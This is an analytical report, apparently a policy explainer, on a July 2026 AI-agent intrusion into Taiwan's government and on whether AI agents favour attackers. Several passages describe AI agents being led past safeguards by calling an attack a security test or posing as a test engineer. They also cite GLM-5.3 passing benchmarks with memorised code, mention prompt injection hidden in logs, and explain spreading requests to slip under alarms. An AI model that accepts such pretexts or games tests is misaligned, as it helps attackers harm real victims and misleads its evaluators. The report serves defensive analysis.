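The lack of defenders in the test may matter less than usual for this comparison. Taiwan's first alert came sixteen days after the operation ended, and no published account describes anyone locking the agents out during its four days. If nobody did, the agents worked in conditions fairly close to those of the test.

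In other ways the tests are harder than the Taiwan attack. The Taiwan agents could go from a guessed password to an internal system in a few steps rather than 32. They also did not need a new browser flaw, which is what ExploitBench measures. Most of the weaknesses they used would probably fall in the lower two of AISI's four levels. GLM-5.2 was therefore probably capable of the individual steps, but this does not show that the attackers used it.

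The tests provide less evidence about the start of the attack. A model begins "The Last Ones" with access to the network, while the agents in Taiwan had to find their own way in from a public website. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used 13 scenarios based partly on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In all three, GLM-5.3 used a foothold in one application to reach internal services.

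Irregular also found a problem with tests that use public code. In a separate exercise, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Code memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can identify what has changed, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. It would not have this advantage with a government's private systems, although memorised knowledge of common mistakes, such as accepting unsigned tokens, would still have helped in Taiwan.

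### Refusals

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how testers presented the task. It refused most of the 30 clearly malicious requests that CAISI sent it, but it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks. It also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

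This fits the reported behaviour of the July model, which refused some steps until the operators called the attack a security test. But it does not identify that model as GLM-5.2, because Claude behaved similarly in the Mexican breaches.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution. But CAISI and AISI also found that the safeguards of recent Chinese open-weight models did little to prevent hacking tasks.

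### The argument over open weights

The main argument for restricting open weights is that a release is permanent, whereas the developer of a hosted model can add safeguards or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. Delaying a release also gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available.

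This head start helps most with flaws that a software update can fix. It would have helped less in Taiwan, where the government had left test functions running and allowed guessable passwords. Officials could have fixed both problems at any time without advanced AI, though a longer head start would still have been useful if it had given them a reason to look for such problems.

Opponents of restrictions point out that defenders use these models too. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending data to the developer. A ministry could therefore use one to search security logs that it can't send to a foreign company. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3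 can help defenders. Supporters of restrictions can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest hacking models to organisations that register, but a small company or a foreign agency may not qualify, and it would depend on a provider that could end its access.

Attackers could also switch to hosted models, since frameworks such as Hermes Agent work with either kind. The attackers in Mexico used Claude, and VULONE's operator apparently used many accounts to avoid paying full price. Restrictions would still have some value here, because a hosting company might notice the attack and its records can help investigators.

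A more serious difficulty is that an American or Taiwanese ban on releasing weights would not bind the main developers, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are all Chinese. Such a ban could also leave defenders in those countries more dependent on Chinese models. A week before the Taiwan attack, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to keep strong hacking abilities away from malicious users. He was commenting on a warning from the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

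That is a good argument against relying on restrictions, but a weaker one against trying to slow future releases, because attackers who already have GLM-5.2 would still benefit from a better model. At least one Chinese developer has shown some willingness to limit the risks. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. The delay was modest, at half the time Taiwan's August notice gave agencies just to take exposed test and backup systems off the internet.

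The companies that warn about open models also sell closed ones. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* criticises a few leading laboratories for calling open models dangerous while presenting their own as protection. The criticism of their motives is fair, but it does not apply to AISI, which sells no models and describes both the benefits of open weights and the risk of permanent misuse.

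Until the model used in the July attack is identified, the attack gives little support to either side of the debate over releasing model weights. If the attackers used a hosted model, the attack would be better evidence of a failure in the hosting company's monitoring than of the danger of releasing weights.

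## Official counts of Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan

Taiwan's National Security Bureau (NSB), an intelligence agency, counted 960,620,609 attempts by China's "cyber army" to get into the island's critical infrastructure in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China intensifies Cyber-Attacks on Taiwan as Energy Sector Sees Tenfold Spike*. That is about 2.63 million a day. Most of these attempts probably achieved nothing, so the total is a poor guide to how unusual the July 2026 attack was, and records of actual break-ins are more useful.

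### The bureau's figures for 2025

The daily average was 1.23 million in 2023 and 2.46 million in 2024, according to the Taipei Times. The bureau puts the rise in 2025 at 6%, although the rounded averages give nearly 7%. Its count covers nine sectors, including government agencies, energy, hospitals, finance and food. Attempts rose tenfold against the energy sector and 54% against emergency services and hospitals, but fell by about half against water and finance. Attackers therefore seem to have changed their priorities as well as making slightly more attempts overall.

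The NSB also divides China's hacking by method.

| Method | Share | How it works | Reported in the July attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in hardware and software | 57% | The attacker gets in through faulty equipment or programs, often ones that lack an update | Partly; most of the faults were in how the government had set up its systems |
| Denial of service | 21% | Many computers flood a service with requests to slow or stop it | No |
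| Social engineering | 18% | An email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or file | No |
| Supply chain | 4% | The attacker gets in through a supplier | The agents scanned government IT suppliers |

The bureau named five Chinese groups as the most active: BlackTech, Flax Typhoon, Mustang Panda, APT41 and UNC3886. Nobody has publicly linked any of them to the July attack.

China routinely denies all hacking allegations, according to CyberScoop's *Taiwan blames Chinese ‘cyber army’*, and accuses Taiwan of hacking in return. Beijing counted nearly 4,000 incidents, while Taiwan counted 960 million attempts, so comparing the two figures would not show which side attacks more.

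### "Hybrid warfare" and the timing of attacks

Taiwanese officials usually present these figures as part of China's "hybrid warfare". Blanchard and Satter explain that Taiwan uses the term for a mix of daily military drills, disinformation and cyberattacks meant to force the island to accept Chinese sovereignty. In 中央社's *林飛帆：台灣每天遭網攻280萬次 防衛經驗受歐洲重視* (2026), Lin Fei-fan, a deputy head of Taiwan's National Security Council, also includes damage to undersea cables. The Ministry of Digital Affairs used "hybrid" differently in its statement on the July attack, to describe hackers working alongside AI agents.

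The NSB reported "a certain extent of correlation" between hacking and Chinese military patrols near Taiwan. According to Particle.news' *Taiwan Reports 2.63 Million Daily Cyberattacks in 2025*, attacks increased during 23 of 40 patrols. If attacks were equally likely to rise or fall during any patrol, 23 or more increases would still occur about one time in five. This count is therefore weak evidence of coordination, though the evidence would be stronger if the increases were large.

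Political events may better explain the peaks. Focus Taiwan's *China launched 2.63 million daily cyberattacks against Taiwan in 2025* (2026) reports that attempts peaked around the first anniversary of President Lai Ching-te's inauguration in May, and rose again when Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim visited Europe in November. webindia123's *China suspected of intensifying cyberwarfare against Taiwan ahead of local elections* (2026) reports about 300 million attacks in May, 200 million in November and 100 million in April. If these figures belong to the same count as the yearly total, those three months account for more than 60% of it, and the rest of the year averaged only about 1.3 million attacks a day.

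### What the bureau counts

The NSB did not say how many of the attempts succeeded, but an August editorial in the Taipei Times called them "cyberbreaches". In September 2026, Taiwan's digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, gave a similar figure of 2.6 million a day, but said this did not mean 2.6 million successful break-ins. *台灣日均260萬次網路攻擊 數位部長點名境外勢力* (何, 2026) reports the minister's explanation that such counts can include scans, probes and blocked attempts.

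Automatic defences can produce very large counts. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' IT department blocked more than seven million malicious attacks from outside in one month, according to 數位發展部's *第25次主管會議紀錄* (2026), the minutes of a managers' meeting in June. A program that checks a thousand addresses for an open login page might add a thousand to such a total without getting into any of them.

It is also unclear how the bureau decided that an attempt came from China. 數位發展部's *114年度國家資通安全情勢報告* (2026), the ministry's annual security report, found that about 60% of the addresses used in attacks on government networks in 2025 were abroad. Of those, 52% were in the United States, 11% in the Netherlands and 6% in Japan. These addresses mostly belong to machines that attackers pass through, so the bureau must have either used other evidence to identify Chinese attackers or assumed their origin.

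Officials disagree on the attackers and the total. In September, Lin Yi-jing named China, North Korea, Iran and Russia as the main sources. 謝 (2026) reports in *梁文傑：中共對台網路侵擾每天258萬次 盼投開票日順利* that in November a spokesman for the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, attributed the NSB's latest figure of 2.58 million a day entirely to China. That same month, the digital minister gave a figure of 2.8 million a day for government networks, according to 謝 (2026) in *數發部：台灣政府網路每日平均遭受約280萬次入侵嘗試*.

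The 2.58 million figure is an average for attacks on government agencies from January to September 2026. July had the most detected threats, at 185.6 million, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Says China-Linked False or Disputed Information Rose About 48%* (2026). The NSB suspected that the activity was connected to November's local elections.

The AI attack was probably too small to explain July's record. If the agents had sent ten requests a second without a break for four days, they would have made about 3.5 million requests, or 2% of the month's total. Someone watching only the total could easily have missed an attack of that size.

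### Why 726 incidents give no success rate

Taiwanese government agencies reported 726 security incidents in 2025, 29 fewer than in 2024, according to Central News Agency's *726 Cybersecurity Incidents Reported by Taiwan Government Agencies in 2025* (2026). These figures exclude successful attacks by testers during official drills. Unauthorised access accounted for 68.6% of the incidents (about 498). Agencies grade each incident from 1 to 4 by its effects, and 87% were in grade 1, the lowest. About 21 were in grade 3, and none were in grade 4.

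Dividing 960 million attempts by 726 incidents gives one incident for every 1.3 million attempts. That looks like evidence of excellent defences, but the two numbers describe different things:

- The attempts cover nine sectors, including hospitals, banks and food. The incidents cover only government agencies.
- The NSB attributes all of the attempts to China. The incidents could have come from anyone, and 15.4% of them were equipment problems, which may not have involved an attacker at all.
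- One incident can follow thousands of attempts and affect many accounts.
- An agency can report an incident only after learning about it. A break-in that nobody notices still adds to the real number of successes, but not to the 726.

The last problem may be large. According to the ministry's annual report, agencies discovered 73% of the incidents they reported in 2025 after receiving a security alert. This suggests that agencies often depend on someone else to notice an intruder, though drills may have raised the share.

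Drills change the figures considerably. Agencies reported 158 incidents in August 2025, but the Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) attributed 53% of them to successful attacks in drills, leaving about 74. The annual report appears to include drills in its breakdown by type, which would help explain why its figure for unauthorised access is 57% rather than 68.6%.

Calculating a success rate would require tracking the same set of attempts from the first request to the outcome. The drills come closer to this than the national totals do. In 2025, testers examined 3,823 public-facing systems at 71 agencies and found 441 weaknesses across 39 of them, including 86 in the two most serious categories. Months before July 2026, the Taiwanese government had good evidence that an attacker who searched its websites systematically would find ways in.

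### What attacks looked like before July 2026

According to the ministry's annual report, advanced persistent threat groups (skilled attackers who pursue a target over a long period) sent five waves of emails to government staff in 2025. The report does not identify which country the groups worked for.

In the first wave, the attackers sent emails to find out which addresses were in use, then sent malicious files disguised as ordinary shortcuts. In the second, they wrote from accounts they had taken over, using subjects such as internal announcements. The third used messages about volunteer recruitment to install a backdoor. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs warned about such emails in its report for August 2025. In the fourth, the attackers put malicious files in password-protected archives and sent the password as a picture, which is harder for automatic scanners to read. The last wave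 used links to files on legitimate cloud services. Each wave needed a member of staff to open something, whereas the agents in July 2026 reportedly got in without tricking anyone.

In another case from 2025, a maintenance company had installed AnyDesk, a program for controlling a computer remotely, on a government web server without limiting who could connect. Attackers guessed the password, logged in and moved on to other machines. The agents in the July attack also used guessed passwords to reach further systems.

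In a third case, which Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) described in December 2025, attackers used a flaw in an agency's remote-access system to log in and create a new account. They then connected to a database server and installed malicious software. The agency had not updated its firewall, and its licence for software that blocks intruders had expired.

The NSB gives less detail about its examples from the energy sector, but it does blame China for them. Hackers probed energy companies' network equipment and industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery. Particle.news' *Taiwan Reports 960 Million China-Linked Cyberattacks in 2025* adds that they planted malicious software during software upgrades. Energy companies were therefore already an established target when the July agents scanned them.

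### TeamT5's finding on AI and attack volume

Chinese hackers were already using AI by then. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to write malware. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports this finding, but not the period it covers, the number of attacks before and after, or how TeamT5 counted them.

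The evidence that these groups used AI is better than the evidence for the doubling. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs showing that DeepSeek was used at several stages of attacks. Huapi used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company and then used Claude Code to move around inside its systems. It got past the model's safeguards by posing as an engineer running security tests, an excuse similar to the one used in the July attack. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) also found that China-aligned groups used generative AI to improve their attack code and build malicious software in the first half of 2026.

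Even if the number of attacks did double, AI may not have caused all of the increase. The groups could have hired more people or received more orders, or TeamT5 could have become better at recognising their attacks. Comparing these groups with similar ones that had not started using AI would help separate these explanations.

The NSB's figures cannot show whether serious operations have increased. They rose only 6% in 2025, and the 2026 average for government agencies is close to the 2025 average for all critical infrastructure. But the total is made up largely of scans, so it would hardly change if a group went from 20 serious operations a year to 40.

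### What was familiar and what was new

The July attack targeted government agencies, energy companies and suppliers, all of which appear in the NSB's report on 2025. The weaknesses had also been seen before. Attackers had guessed passwords in the AnyDesk case, and drills had found faulty access controls on many websites.

Some headlines overstated how new the use of AI was. In its March 2026 annual report, the ministry described HexStrike-AI, an automated testing platform that hackers had used to write attack code and retry after errors. The ministry warned that such tools had cut the time between a flaw being disclosed and being widely exploited from days or weeks to minutes. The suspects in the BOSSAI case had also allegedly used agents against Taiwanese emergency services since April. However, judging by the ministry's descriptions, none of the five government break-ins it chose as examples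 from 2025 involved an AI agent.

The speed of the July attack was more unusual. The ministry cites research by the American security company CrowdStrike, which found that Chinese groups had moved from broad, fast attacks to carefully targeted ones in which they stay hidden for long periods. The July agents did almost the opposite, finishing within four days. The ministry does not say how long the earlier break-ins took, so there is no direct measure of how much faster the agents were.

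Teams of hackers could already work on several targets at once by dividing up a network, but in July a program assigned the work. Hackers had also used free tools for years, but a person normally had to decide which one to run and what to do with its output. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, which are also free, could make many of those decisions for the July operators. This is probably the clearest difference from the 2025 cases.

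## Whether AI agents favour attackers over defenders

If free software can make decisions that used to need a skilled hacker, attacks should become cheaper. Dream drew a broad conclusion from this. Its blog post, as Liu quotes it, states that "the cost of running a competent attack has collapsed", while the cost of defending against one has not. The argument has three steps:

1. AI agents have made a competent attack much cheaper.
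2. Defending against such an attack costs as much as before.
3. Attackers therefore gain on defenders.

Trey Ford of Bugcrowd makes nearly the same argument in SecureWorld. The first step is largely right and the second is partly right. The third doesn't follow from the first two alone, because it also depends on how much a given amount of defence lowers an attacker's chance of success.

### The cost of attacking

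Defenders have long benefited from what Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls "attacker scarcity". Skilled hackers were rare and expensive, so they could attack only a limited number of organisations. Agents weaken that protection even if they are mediocre hackers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that attackers already expect to fail often and need only a few successes to profit when each attempt is cheap.

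The July attack used free frameworks to pursue as many as eight lines of attack at once for four days, and one person could probably have afforded to run the model. Some attackers don't pay for their models at all. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google found attackers running AI on their victims' cloud accounts.

The main objection is that building the Taiwan system took skill, but the operators could reuse it. If it cost $30,000 to build and $1,000 to run for each attack (both figures are invented), the first attack would cost $31,000, but thirty attacks would average $2,000 each.

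The objection was also stronger in July than it is now. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) named six ready-made attack frameworks, including PentAGI and the one VULONE's operator used, Cairn. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes them as software for authorised security testing that attackers have adopted. Someone who downloads one can skip much of the work that the Taiwan operators did.

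AI agents can make attacks cheaper without making them better. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that agents need to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful. The agents used in the Taiwan attack were fast and wide-ranging, but their methods were not especially sophisticated.

### The cost of defending

The weaknesses in Taiwan were of known types, and most were easy to fix. Deleting a forgotten test function, for example, takes a programmer very little time. Diana Kelley of Noma Security argues in SecureWorld that defenders can find and fix many such problems before an agent exploits them.

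Finding the function and getting permission to delete it may take much longer. Someone has to check that no other service depends on it, then repeat the search in every other system. Attackers may need only one weakness that defenders missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 21 systems independently has a 5% chance of containing an easy way in. The chance that at least one does is 66% (1 − 0.95²¹). If better maintenance cuts the 5% to 1%, the chance falls to 19%, which is still high for a well-run government.

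However, one way in is enough only if the attacker can reach something valuable from it. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation as a network of connected systems and finds that the organisation is more resilient when those connections are weaker. In Taiwan, a second login check on the internal systems would have contained much of the damage from the guessed passwords.

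That check would be harder to add than most of the other fixes, because it would affect many systems and all their users. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues that organisations tend to make the easy fixes first, so the flaws that remain are more often faults in a system's basic design. These are hard to correct and often valuable to attackers.

Data on software updates also suggests that defence has not become easier. Sistany cites Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The security company Qualys, which worked on the report, found that the number of cases to deal with had grown by 78%, to 527 million. Teams were about as quick as before with the cases they closed, but they closed a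 smaller share.

These figures predate the strongest hacking models, so they don't show that AI caused the decline. They also measure the installation of updates, and updates would not have closed most of the weaknesses in Taiwan. But they show that organisations can fall behind even on flaws they know attackers are using.

AI may make repair cheaper too. Sistany reports that research systems can write plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some tests. But those tests use flaws that somebody has already found and described. The organisation must also test the patch and persuade customers to install it. Sistany thinks these later steps account for most of the cost but knows of no published breakdown that would confirm or refute this.

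### A worked example

Cheaper attempts make more organisations worth attacking, but fixing common weaknesses makes each attempt less likely to succeed. Good data on which effect is larger is hard to find. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) studies how the costs of attack and defence change the outcome, but it uses illustrative values rather than data from real attacks. The numbers in this example are also invented.

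An attack is worth trying if the chance of success multiplied by the value of the prize is greater than the cost of the attempt. This gives:

smallest prize worth attacking = cost of an attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose there are 10,000 organisations. To an attacker, 100 large ones are worth $1 million each, 900 medium-sized ones are worth $50,000 each and 9,000 small ones are worth $2,000 each. Attackers make one attempt against each organisation worth attacking.

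| Situation | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Smallest prize worth attacking | Organisations attacked | Expected break-ins | Value taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | $20,000 | 20% | $100,000 | 100 | 20 | $20 million |
| Agents; nobody fixes anything | $200 | 20% | $1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | $32.6 million |
| Agents; everyone fixes the common weaknesses | $200 | 2% | $10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | $2.9 million |
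| Agents at a tenth of the cost; everyone fixes them | $20 | 2% | $1,000 | 10,000 | 200 | $3.3 million |
| Agents; only large organisations fix them | $200 | 2% for large, 20% for others | $10,000 for large, $1,000 for others | 10,000 | 1,982 | $14.6 million |

If nobody fixes anything, agents cause a hundred times as many break-ins as human teams did. The value taken rises by only 63%, because the human teams were already attacking the richest targets.

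If everyone fixes the common weaknesses, the number of break-ins returns to 20, because agents make ten times as many organisations worth attacking as before but each attempt is only a tenth as likely to succeed. If attempts then become ten times cheaper again, small organisations are worth attacking too and break-ins rise to 200. In general, break-ins increase if the number of worthwhile targets grows by a larger factor than the chance of success falls.

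In both cases, the value taken falls well below its original level because the large organisations are now much harder to break into. People could therefore conclude that attackers are winning if they count break-ins, but the opposite if they add up the losses.

The example leaves out repeated attempts, which are more likely when agents are cheap to run. Ten independent tries with a 2% chance each would give an 18% chance of at least one success, which would undo most of the benefit of the fixes. Real attempts are less independent, since a login that rejects one forged token will probably reject the next nine for the same reason. But the system used in the Taiwan attack looked up new techniques between waves, so its later attempts were not always repeats.

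The example fits criminals better than spies. A foreign intelligence service would probably have considered Taiwan's justice ministry worth the expense of a human team. Against a target like that, agents mainly let attackers try more often and examine more connected organisations at once.

### Defenders with the same agents

A government can run agents against its own systems before an attacker does, and it can give those agents much better information. The agents that attacked Taiwan had to work out the login system's settings from a public website. The system's administrators could have given their own agents those settings, along with the source code and a list of every connected service.

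The best evidence that early access helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large American organisations in the programme with technology firms in China and Russia that could not join. The American organisations more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed in their software, an increase of about 36 a month each, and took no longer than before to fix them.

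Publishing more flaws could also have helped attackers, but Mosk found no sign that it did. Before the programme, attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so much of the fall could come from a larger total. For example, if the total doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.7%. The finding is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks became less common.

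Mosk could observe when a company released a fix, but not when its customers installed it. Installation times matter because security depends on whichever is slower, finding flaws or patching them, according to *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical study of flaws and attacks. Speeding up only the faster process may therefore achieve little. Patching may already have been the slower process for Taiwan's government. Its testers had found hundreds of weaknesses in 2025, and a longer list from an AI agent would have helped only if staff had time to work through it.

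*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes competitions in which agents attacked other teams' systems while defending identical systems of their own. Neither attack nor defence had a significant advantage once defenders had to fix flaws without interrupting the service. This is some evidence against the idea that AI naturally favours attackers, although mistakes in a competition affect only the participants.

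Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI agents favour attackers for now, because a mistake on a real network can do serious damage. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasons. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an attempt works, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent often can't tell whether a change has made the network safer. A bad patch can also cut off staff as effectively as an attack would, so a person has to approve each important change.

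Chismon's argument applies more to repair than to searching, because an agent that looks for forgotten test functions on a copy of a system can't interrupt the real one. He recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that attackers can also manipulate defensive agents with hidden instructions, a method called prompt injection. For instance, an intruder might hide text in a log that the agent checks, telling it to ignore certain logins.

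### Attacks in autumn 2026

If Dream's argument were right, attacks with AI agents should have become more common after July, but the early evidence was mixed. In September, Google reported that a criminal group had used several agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. But Martin wrote on 22 September that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in cyberattacks.

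Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the rise to widely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Martin reports that the attacks affected organisations in several sectors and that the most prominent framework was Artex. Attackers reportedly used Artex to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

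This supports Dream's claim that attacks have become cheaper, but Martin does not say how many attacks there were before or after September, or what share succeeded. Investigators may also have become better at recognising agents, and may now count incidents as AI attacks that they would once have attributed to ordinary scanning programs.

The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks. These findings strongly suggest that defenders don't need an entirely new kind of protection, but they may still not be safe, because many organisations don't follow good practice. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the threat was growing because attackers could now find, on a large scale, weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated.

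The agents in Taiwan guessed passwords, and misused login credentials were already one of the most common ways into a system. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon figures in which attackers misused credentials in 22% of breaches and exploited software flaws, many of them already public, in 20%.

Agents may soon depend less on such mistakes. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models have solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contains no deliberately planted flaw. On 1 December, the NCSC responded by advising organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. In 2025, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

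### Detecting agents that spread out

Stopping an attack partway would also reduce what attackers gain from cheap attempts. But agents can avoid alarms that count the requests from each internet address by spreading their requests over many addresses. Suppose a portal blocks any address that makes more than 100 login attempts an hour. An attacker who spreads 4,000 attempts an hour evenly over 50 addresses makes only 80 from each and stays below the limit.

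Counting all the attempts on the portal together would catch this attack, but not one that spread the same 4,000 attempts over forty portals run by different agencies. Each agency would see only 100. A lower limit would catch more attackers but also lock out more staff who had forgotten their passwords.

Many attackers still risk detection because they send so many requests. The NCSC describes the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. It isn't known whether the agents in Taiwan spread their requests over many addresses, or whether anyone there had set up an alert that could have caught them.

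Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explain why other common detection methods may fail too. Some methods look for code from earlier attacks, but the malicious program PROMPTFLUX uses a language model to rewrite its own code every hour. Others look for unusual behaviour, which is harder to define once an organisation's own AI agents use the same administrative tools as an intruder.

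A company that hosts a model may also see too little of an attack to recognise it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which two models produced malicious code in 43% of attempts when researchers divided the work between them, compared with 3% when each model worked alone. Neither model's host would necessarily have seen a request that looked dangerous by itself.

They propose several methods that don't depend on the number of requests:

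- **Decoy systems.** No ordinary user has a reason to log in to a decoy, so even one visit is suspicious.
- **Agent IDs.** Legitimate agents would carry a digital credential that other systems could verify. An attacker's agent could go without one, so this would help most where organisations restrict or closely watch agents that have no ID.
- **AI analysis of alarms.** A model would connect minor warnings from different systems and pass the most serious ones to a person.
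- **Shared alerts.** Model companies, cloud companies and governments would combine what each had seen.

Decoys already work against some agents. Sysdig apparently used one to record JADEPUFFER's commands. Some decoys also contain hidden instructions that lead an attacking agent to reveal itself. But attackers can adapt. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an attack agent correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its prompt contained clues for spotting them, and 19% of the time when it didn't. A decoy whose design is public may therefore soon become much less useful.

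Even a weak alarm can be useful if an attack has many steps. An alarm with a 2% chance of catching an intruder at each step would miss a 50-step attack 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and one with a 5% chance would miss it 8% of the time. These figures hold only if each step has an independent chance of setting off the alarm, but an agent that avoids it once may avoid it again in the same way. The alarm also helps only if someone responds in time, so one on the first day in Taiwan would have been of little use if staff had not read it until the fifth.

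### Old systems and small organisations

Attackers are likely to have the advantage in the short run, because organisations have years of neglected problems that agents can search for immediately. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover old weaknesses. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, the NCSC's Chichester says that every organisation has systems it cannot patch, and recommends designing networks to account for them.

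Defenders have better prospects in the long run because a repair can stop every later attempt to use the same weakness. Developers can also have agents check a program before anyone uses it. In some cases they can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a particular property. Sistany notes that such a proof can permanently rule out a whole category of flaw, whereas a patch usually removes a single flaw.

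This improvement is not guaranteed. People keep creating new systems, and AI helps them do it faster. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) describes marketing and design staff who know little about security, build applications with AI coding tools and leave sensitive data open to the internet. Attackers will also respond to better defences. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents an economic model in which more spending on defence gives attackers a greater reason to invest in AI that can defeat it, although each further investment weakens the defence by less than the last.

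A proof about a program's code would not have stopped the attack on Taiwan's passwords. Staff can choose a weak password or leave a test function running at any time, so a government would have to keep checking for these mistakes as long as it used the system.

Money affects who benefits first. Large technology companies received Mythos Preview early and have engineers who can act on its findings. A small clinic may not have anyone who can tell whether a flaw reported by an agent is real. In the worked example, large organisations that fix their common weaknesses suffer two break-ins instead of 20, while attackers break into 1,980 smaller organisations that they previously ignored.

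Large organisations are not always safer, however. A national government has far more connected systems than a clinic, and so more places where somebody can forget a test function. Smaller organisations can also benefit from work that others pay for. A large company that hosts a clinic's email, for example, can install a security update for all its customers at once. Mosk also found that independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the programme began, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. AI had made their work less necessary at the richest companies, so they spent more time on software the new model had not yet examined.

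## How governments and insurers have responded

About two months before the attack, Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security advised agencies and companies to require a second check at login and to close test interfaces they did not need. Both measures address weaknesses that the AI agents reportedly used in July. Much of the advice that Taiwan and other governments have published since then is the same.

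### Taiwan's warnings before the attack

The March warning about OpenClaw was meant for people who used the program themselves. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' Administration for Cyber Security recommended isolating the agent from other systems, giving it its own accounts with logins that expire, manually approving risky actions such as sending email, and checking any add-on "skill" before installing it. It also recommended writing safety rules into the agent's long-term memory, because an agent that runs for a long time summarises its older instructions and may lose some of them. These safeguards could not have restrained the July attackers, who ran their own copies and wanted the agents to break into systems.

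Legislators raised OpenClaw with the digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, that same month. According to the Taipei Times, he said the ministry would watch how AI agents developed before deciding whether to use them in government systems. He expected the government to adopt them eventually and said it should propose guidelines first.

Digital Watch's *Taiwan urges stronger defences amid AI-driven cyber threats* reports that the administration's May warning named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster. The administration advised organisations to fix known flaws, keep backups offline, give each account only the access it needs, use multi-factor authentication (a second check at login), and disable unnecessary external services and test interfaces.

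In June, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs cited a forecast that about 66,000 software flaws would be added to the public catalogue in 2026, up from an earlier forecast of 59,427. Only about 7% were likely to be exploitable in practice, so an agency with limited staff could fix those first. The advice is sensible, but software updates would have done little to stop the July attack.

On 21 May, the administration also began joint security audits of 15 major IT suppliers on behalf of 121 agencies. The Ministry of Digital Affairs lists a visit to one supplier on 2 July, the second day of the attack by Dream's account. The audits may have helped protect the suppliers that the AI agents scanned, but an auditor at a supplier's office would not necessarily see a test function that an agency had left running.

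### The laws in force

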